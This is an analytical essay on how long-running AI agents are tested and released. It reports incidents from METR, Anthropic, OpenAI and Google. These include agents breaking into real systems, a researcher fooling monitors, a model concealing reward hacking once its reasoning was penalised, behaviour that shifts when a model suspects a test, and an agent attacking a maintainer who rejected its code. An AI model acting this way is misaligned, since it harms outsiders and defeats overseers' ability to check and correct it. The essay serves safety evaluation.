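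Agents therefore need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The weekend programmer could similarly tell the agent that it may leave a file untranslated if it adds a note explaining the problem.

### What METR found inside four companies

A few months before the Hugging Face attack, METR examined whether a company could lose control of its own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

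METR investigated whether the agents could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To judge the means, METR used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR. Where progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

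The evidence on motive included incidents from system cards, incidents that companies had reported to METR privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated the incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its limits and by how much it had done to conceal this.

To judge how much opportunity a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing one. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because current models need to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, METR expected that they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

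METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

The July incident partly fits this conclusion. OpenAI had started the test runs itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but hundreds of agents spent days doing unauthorised work before the company knew. OpenAI stopped the runs once it began to investigate.

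The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR acknowledges making compromises. Any company could have dropped out without the public hearing about it, and all of them could redact information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. These compromises are more likely to make the risk look too small than too large. The finding that agents could start a small deployment is therefore more credible than the finding that they couldn't sustain one, which relies more on what companies disclosed about their own defences.

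### Searching the old records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later realised that this search had missed some runs, which led it to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, far more than people could read. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents of similar severity.

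Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, partly because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated. Researchers at Anthropic later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its run and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

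Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake, so it also needs to examine what the agent did.

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unwanted behaviour, according to news reports collected by Parekh. Some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and others from the real world. In one real-world case, OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June. The number of episodes is a poor measure of harm, because an episode can be anything from a failed attempt to a break-in.

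Companies still largely decide what the public learns about these episodes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on a voluntary framework for disclosing them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), METR's president, argued to a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

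### The case for worrying less

These incidents don't show that an agent is more dangerous than the person who would otherwise do the work. People delete databases too, especially when tired or hurried. If a programmer makes a serious mistake once in 500,000 actions and an agent once in a million, giving the job to the agent halves the number of serious mistakes. None of the incident reviews measured how often people make such mistakes in the same work, so agents could already be making fewer of them than people in many jobs.

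Most of what agents do is also minor and easy to reverse. The worst incidents came from hacking tests in which companies had removed the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something. Even then, Anthropic's first search found harm in only about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 333 in the invented example. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Safeguards also made a large difference. OpenAI built a test from the July incident and found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. In the invented example, a 100-fold reduction would cut 30 harmful actions a day to about two a week. Some agents in the July incident refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

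This is a strong case for a single careful user, but a weaker one for a company that sells the model, because the company has to consider every customer's runs together. If the number of runs also grew 100-fold, the company would be back to 30 harmful actions a day. The comparison with a hurried person also works best for isolated slips, since ten thousand copies of one model might make the same serious mistake on the same afternoon, which ten thousand programmers rarely do. The 100-fold figure comes from a failure that OpenAI already knew about, so the benefit could be smaller for a failure it hasn't yet seen.

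### Length, number of runs and access

Three million runs of ten actions each and 10,000 runs of 3,000 actions each both total 30 million actions. If one action in a million is harmful, regardless of run length, both sets of runs will produce about 30 harmful actions. The expected number of harmful actions therefore grows with the total number of actions, whether the increase comes from longer runs or more runs. The other risks differ between long and short runs.

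| Risk | What increases it most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw causing harm in many places | Number of runs | Copies of a model fail in the same situations |
| Late discovery | Length, if people check only at the end | Later work builds on the mistake |
| Gathered permissions | Length | The agent keeps whatever access it finds |
| Persistence on an impossible task | Length | The agent has time left after its legitimate ideas run out |
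| Hostile instructions | Access to outside text, then length | The agent has to read an instruction to obey it |
| Destroying live data | Access | One command can be enough |

People can also discover problems late because there are too many runs to review, as Anthropic's search of its records showed. An agent can damage only what it can reach, so its access affects the severity of every risk in the table.

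For the weekend programmer, limiting the agent's access is probably the best protection, since it works even if the agent misbehaves in a way nobody expected. Checking the work on Saturday evening would also help, but by then the agent would already have run for 24 hours.

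## Why tests before release can miss behaviour in long runs

The weekend programmer has to rely on the company that tested the model. Before a release, a company typically runs the model on many tasks and looks for harmful actions. Finding none is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many runs the company tried and how closely they resembled an unsupervised weekend of work on a bank's software.

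### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model does serious harm in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n test runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

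After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 0.3%. That is the rate in the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million chance of a fault per action led to about 30 harmful actions a day across 10,000 runs. The table assumes that each test run lasts 30 hours and that 100 run at a time.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 hours |
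| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 375 days |

Even in the last row, one of every 10,000 daily runs could be harmful. A company with enough spare chips could finish sooner by running thousands of tests at once, but someone would still have to check them all.

Companies do try long runs before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The result is impressive evidence of ability, but a single harmless run can't rule out harm in even 90% of such runs.

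Short tests are much cheaper, but 1,000 tests of 100 actions add up to only 100,000 actions. With a one-in-a-million fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The testers would see no fault about nine times out of ten. They would need 30,000 short tests to match the three million actions in 1,000 long runs. Even then, the short tests would be equivalent to the long runs only if action 2,500 of a run were no riskier than action 25. If a fault appears only after the context window fills, or after the agent has come across a password, 100-action tests will not reveal it, however many are run.

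The formula also treats every run as independent. If testers try 50 scenarios 20 times each, and a fault depends entirely on the scenario, they have 50 independent tests for it, not 1,000. Even if the fault never appears, it could still occur in about 6% of scenarios.

An agent can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, so using 1,000 scenarios once each also has a drawback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and found that performance varied substantially between runs. Good tests of long work therefore need many scenarios and several attempts at each, but the cost of such tests discourages both.

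### Shorter and tidier than real work

Wang and colleagues report that on the shortest versions of their robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 96% of the time. On the longest versions, the rates were 7% and 4%. Anyone who saw only the short versions would have thought both models nearly reliable. These are older models, however, and the tests measured ability rather than safety.

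Some changes in behaviour may develop only over a long run. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to the model. Excess caution is mostly a nuisance, but a short test would presumably miss growing recklessness just as easily.

A longer test isn't necessarily more realistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that three things can vary independently: the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. An agent could take hundreds of small actions in a test without filling its context window, so the test would not show whether the agent still follows its instructions after compaction.

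In real use, people also react to what an agent does. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed. Many coding tests score a change automatically and then end, so the agent has nobody to pressure.

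Tests with one agent also miss behaviour that arises when agents interact. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents influenced one another's decisions, which nobody could have seen by testing the model alone.

Differences in tools and instructions can make a model behave worse in a test than in real use, as well as better. ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness made OpenAI's models much less likely to break into infrastructure, so a company that tests only the bare model may overstate some risks to its own customers. But customers who rent the model and build their own harness don't get that protection.

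Outside testers often see even less of the system that customers will use. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release through the kind of interface that programmers use to rent a model, with some extra information from Anthropic. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one test and on what Anthropic told it. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

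Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, which appears in the system card. METR tested a version that its later report calls "Model 3 Early", which may not be exactly the model customers received. The evaluation was about ability in AI research, so it isn't evidence that the model behaves well when left running over a weekend. Kinniment and colleagues warn that even ability in this area is becoming harder to establish.

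### Too few people to read the records

A test can produce the behaviour testers are looking for without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk (risk from the model's own misbehaviour rather than from people misusing it). On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Its records had contained evidence of one of those incidents since January.

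Long runs make such oversights more likely. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run from Kirgis and colleagues' series of research tests. The main agent used tools 554 times, started 79 subagents and went through eight compactions. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the subagents. One person reading at a normal speed would need roughly 16 working weeks to read it all, and much of it would make sense only to a specialist.

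Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, and colleagues built software that puts the events of a run on a single timeline. Language models label what the agent was doing at each stage, and a reviewer can click through from a label to the original text. For this run, the timeline showed a lot of operational work and paper-writing but little sign of a sustained effort to generate hypotheses, which a reviewer would have struggled to see from the final paper.

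The labels can be wrong, though. Several models may give the same wrong label, and the software labels a subagent by what the main agent asked it to do, which isn't always what it did. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that analysts have wide latitude in choosing the reviewing model, the instructions and the unit of analysis, so two reasonable teams could draw different conclusions from the same run.

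Missed events weaken the statistics directly. If reviewers catch a share d of harmful runs, a clean record of n runs can rule out only rates above about:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

In Rahman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of failed software runs. If a reviewing model missed harmful actions as often, 1,000 apparently clean runs would still be consistent with harmful actions in up to about 0.9% of runs, compared with 0.3% if the model caught them all.

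### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have probably improved at this since.

Anthropic checks both a model's internal activity and its written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the internal activity reviews records from automated tests of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion seems to have affected a choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in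 43% of records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

The post's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. This criticism is fair, because the safety results would stand if the model merely wrote more careful explanations in those 43%, but would be far too optimistic if it avoided harmful actions that it would have taken at a bank.

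Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites a study in which models' reasoning about being tested could reduce hidden misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Developers could compare a model's behaviour with and without this reasoning and report the results with every release.

*SayDo* (2026) reports a test of models that control simulated robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39% of the rest. Suppose suspicion caused the whole difference and the model was suspicious in half of its episodes. The measured rate would then be 31.5%, but customers should expect 39%.

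But suspicion may not have caused the difference. An obviously dangerous request looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse, so the episodes in which the model suspected a test might have been safer anyway. The researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be the correct answer, but it guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

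Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's hacking tests, models that had written that their surroundings were simulated attacked real organisations.

It isn't clear whether longer tests make models more or less likely to recognise that they are being tested. In *SayDo*, models voiced suspicion in 19% of episodes with a single response but only 6% of those in which they acted, saw the result and acted again. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, and the GPT models rarely returned enough reasoning to judge. A long test also gives a model more chances to notice something artificial. If each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up a clue, a run of 3,000 actions would turn up at least one clue about 95% of the time.

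### Google's accidental penalty

Reviewers with too much to read often search an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating, because models frequently write down what they are about to do. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

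During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably have mistaken the change for an improvement.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, which is only a rough assumption, silent ones became about four times as common:

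1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

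At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But a fall in mentions could be mistaken for a fall in cheating if no one also checked the solutions.

Avoiding this particular penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with the KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from departing too far from its starting point. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This weakens METR's argument that readable reasoning makes monitors hard to fool.

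### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

Even when a test finds no unwanted behaviour, testers can learn more from it by asking how likely each scenario was to produce that behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often each request would produce the behaviour if the model answered it many times. For most requests the chance is tiny, so the few with the highest chance account for much of the risk.

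The researchers found that the chances for the worst requests grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each chance p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest requests, if one in n has a score of at least ψ, the relationship is close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to values of n far larger than the test. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

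| Rarity of the request | Chance that it triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The chances, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8, each two thirds of the one before. A test of 1,000 requests, each tried once, would almost certainly have shown no failures. According to the forecast, a company serving 100,000 requests should expect to receive one that goes wrong about once in 60 tries.

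When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst request, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 30 harmful actions a day could mean 3 or 300 in practice.

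The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, which a short, tidy test can't guarantee. It is also much harder to apply to long runs. Jones and colleagues could read the chance of a particular answer directly from the model's probabilities in most of their experiments. But a harmful action in the twentieth hour of a run depends on thousands of earlier choices and tool outputs, so testers would have to repeat the whole run. They would need tens of thousands of repetitions to measure a chance of 1 in 10,000 for a single scenario.

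Examples of rare behaviour would help testers too, because they could study what leads up to it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how efficiently a method can generate realistic examples, meaning records that the original model might have produced. Its baseline method samples from the model, keeps the records that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model on them. None of the earlier training methods the researchers tried did better than this baseline.

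The baseline first needs some genuine examples of the behaviour. If it occurs in 0.3% of runs, testers would need about 333 runs, or 10,000 agent-hours, to find each example. The benchmark's behaviours are also mostly simple text patterns, such as profanity or switching languages, which are far easier to detect than a misuse of permissions.

### Replaying real runs and simulating long ones

Testers can avoid much of that cost by replaying real runs. They take the record of a run, cut it off shortly before a risky decision and let a new model continue from there. They can repeat the decision hundreds of times without rerunning the twenty hours that led up to it. Anthropic used such restarts to investigate Claude Mythos 5's attack, and OpenAI replayed earlier cases to test its new safeguards.

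A replay works well for checking whether a known failure has gone away. It works less well for finding new ones, because a better model might have reached a different situation by that point in the run. The record also contains only the responses to the old agent's actions. If the new agent opens a file that the old one never opened, testers need a saved copy of the machine or a simulation to supply the contents.

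Simulations let testers create situations that haven't happened yet. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulated jobs with at least 14 models from six companies to look for serious misbehaviour. A search like this can show that a model is capable of a harmful action and what prompts it, but not how often customers will see that action, because the researchers chose situations that seemed likely to cause trouble.

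### What companies learn from their own use

Internal deployment comes closest to real conditions, with real tools, full-length jobs and many agents at once. OpenAI saw its long-running model fail there in ways that its earlier tests had missed.

Internal use can also supply many runs. If 500 employees each start one long job every working day for four weeks, the company has 10,000 runs, and seeing no failures would rule out failure rates above about 0.03%. That limit is one-tenth of the one from 1,000 test runs, provided that somebody checks the work and the runs are reasonably independent. But employees may give better instructions than customers do and notice mistakes sooner, and their agents may encounter hostile text less often. The model is also acting on real systems, so the company may discover a dangerous failure only when it causes harm.

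Outside researchers can examine this evidence without waiting for a release. METR designed its study of four companies to cover each company's internal use of AI and to be repeated periodically rather than at each model release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR refers readers to its later assessment inside Anthropic for its broader view of automated research. That assessment drew on much more internal information than the prerelease test.

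More access still left some questions unresolved. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

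## How fast models are released, and why

Anthropic released four new models during METR's study of the company, which took about eleven weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that the next model, Claude Fable 5.2, was the first released since METR's report, which had come out four days earlier.

### A year of releases

This table lists the main models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released to customers between November 2025 and November 2026. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and Google announcements such as *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The date for GPT-5.5 comes from an unofficial timeline by ScriptByAI (2026), and the date for Gemini 3.6 Flash comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation.

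| Date | Company | Model | Days since the company's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
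| 19 May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | – |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 |
| 21 July 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 45 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 |
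| 13 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 84 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 48 |
| 10 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 75 |

That makes 20 releases in just under a year, or about one every 19 days. The true pace was faster, because the table leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models and Google's larger Gemini 3 models, which were still previews in June. It also omits GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose launch dates aren't in OpenAI's notes.

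Anthropic's average gap was 44 days. Its first two gaps were 70 days or more, and none since has exceeded 48. OpenAI's gaps show no clear trend.

### Days for testing, months for understanding

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

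Since then, some models have had more time before release. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after realising that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It gave the model to a limited set of organisations first. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks before releasing it, and Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reports that the US government and selected cyber defenders were testing it in the meantime. They may have started before the announcement.

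But the tasks that need testing have also become longer. The leading model of April 2025, o3, had a time horizon of about two hours, while companies now sell models for jobs that last days. Testers can start many 30-hour runs at once, but if they want to learn from each round before designing the next, they can fit only four rounds into five days.

Companies rarely announce when their own staff start using a model. During the Bun rewrite, agents running a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 were changing code on 6 May, 34 days before the model's public launch. AI/ML API's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 19 May that the company was already using that model internally and would release it the next month. EvoLink's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), another vendor's post, reports that it still wasn't out on 12 August,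 85 days after Pichai's statement.

*GPT 6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect.ai, estimates that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on GPT-6 Astra and resumed it on 28 August, six days before the release. If so, the finished model was less than a week old when the first customers received it. Testers could have worked with earlier versions, but those safety results may not hold for the final one.

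Understanding a model takes much longer than six days. These are three cases at Anthropic:

| What people were trying to find out | Time it took | Anthropic models in the table released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (METR's assessment) | About 11 weeks | 2 |
| Whether Anthropic's risk report of 15 July was right (METR's review, published 5 November) | 16 weeks | 3 |
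| Whether any test run in January had harmed outsiders | About 7 months | 5 |

The third case is the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model in February and did not discover the break-in until August. By then, the company had released four more of the models in the table without knowing about the break-in.

Ability also grows while people investigate. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so over METR's eleven weeks, or 77 days, horizons would grow by a factor of:

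2^(77/110) ≈ 1.62

An assessment could therefore be right about every model it covered and still report much shorter time horizons than those of the models on sale when it was published.

More testing staff would shorten some of these delays, and more chips would shorten others. For example, doing 3,000 test runs at a time instead of 100 would cut the 375-day test of 30,000 long runs to under two weeks, if the company were willing to use its chips for this and somebody could check the results.

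### What sets the pace

Competition is the most visible pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day in February, and in November they and Google all released models within eight days. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground on its rivals after months of delays.

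The companies compete on price as well as ability. Claude Fable 5.2 came out at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. Eight days later, OpenAI cut the price of its top model by 20%, to the same $8 and $40. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

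The trend in time horizons gives a rough estimate of how far a company falls behind by delaying a release. If rivals' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model released a month late will compete with models whose horizons are about 21% longer than if it had come out on time. If every company waits a month, none of them loses ground to the others. This gives a company a good reason to support a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

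Investors add to the pressure to release quickly. Gizmodo described GPT-6 as arriving in a "make-or-break period" for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. BriefTea's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.2 Ahead Of Blockbuster IPO* reported that the model came out amid talk of a large share sale by Anthropic. A share sale can also encourage caution, because a serious incident just before it would be very expensive. But a new model reliably brings good publicity, while extra testing only makes bad publicity less likely later.

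A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to release another model if the new one does the same work with less computing. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra models were using so much computing power, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs 40% less to run than Claude Opus 5, which had come out only 60 days before.

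Cheaper models also encourage longer runs. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price by 75% for rereading text the model had already processed. An agent rereads its record at every step, so this should make long-running agents cheaper to operate, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) points out. Customers can then afford more unsupervised work soon after a release, when people know least about how the model behaves.

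Agents speed up software development, including work on the companies' own software. Google's engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Gemini 4 Argon and undid nearly a third fewer changes, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google's Chrome team used the model to finish months of restructuring in weeks. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which suggests that AI is also reducing the time it takes to develop the next model. Testing may not speed up as much, because a 30-hour run still takes 30 hours unless the model itself gets faster.

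A company gets much of this benefit before it releases a model, so its staff may depend on the model before testing is finished. Anthropic reports that during prerelease testing, Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin model, Mythos 5.2, helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A tester who finds a problem at that stage has to persuade colleagues to give up a tool that already saves them weeks of work.

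Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argued at a September briefing that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also suggested that published tests may not represent how the companies use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan gave no specific case, but the summer's incidents support his argument because the models involved were running without their usual safeguards.

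### What insiders said in 2026

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a warning that spread widely online, Coxon accused the major AI companies of racing recklessly towards superintelligence without adequate safeguards. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that other researchers shared the concern that safety was falling behind.

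Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with its rivals, though he admitted that they might not agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also supported coordinated pacing, and the company confirmed that it had already paused some training runs. On 12 September NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had joined the calls for a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay its share sale.

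Public releases did not slow down afterwards. The table lists 15 releases in the 288 days up to GPT-6 Astra, and five in the 66 days after 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that date. The executives may still have been sincere, because they were talking mainly about developing new models, and a company that slows its training in September may still have finished models to release in November. If development did slow, the gaps between releases should be longer, or the improvements smaller, in 2027.

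David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism is especially important because outsiders rely heavily on the safety reports to judge OpenAI's models.

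On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

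OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

"Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and the account concerns unreleased models. But these employees have seen the models work for long periods, which outside testers rarely do. Much of the worry in this case came from inside, while public arguments about release are usually between worried outsiders and confident companies.

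### The case for releasing quickly

Supporters of quick release argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss. The difference in volume supports their argument. If customers start 10,000 long runs a day, they reach 30,000 runs in three days, which would take testers 375 days. Customers also bring odd requests, messy files and impatient colleagues, which testers are unlikely to think of simulating.

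Faults in long unsupervised runs, though, can go unnoticed for a long time. A customer who gets a bad answer in a chat can complain within a minute, but a bank whose new program miscalculates interest on 29 February may not find out for years, and may never trace the error to the model. AI companies' own records help only for a while. Anthropic by default requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring, but the company took about seven months to find the January incident in its own test records.

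The next release may also arrive before the fault appears. Take the earlier example of a model that goes wrong only in a situation that arises on one day in 100. Over Anthropic's average gap of 44 days, the chance that it arises at least once is:

1 − 0.99^44 ≈ 36%

In nearly two-thirds of cases, the company would release the next model before seeing the fault in the current one. Later experience will still be useful if the new model has the same fault, but if its faults are different, customers have to start discovering them from scratch.

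A second argument for fast release is that defenders need the best tools, because attackers will eventually get similar ones. Fortune reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model to fend off the July attack after safeguards on American models hindered its defence. Defenders who have to wait months for a model may be vulnerable to attack in the meantime.

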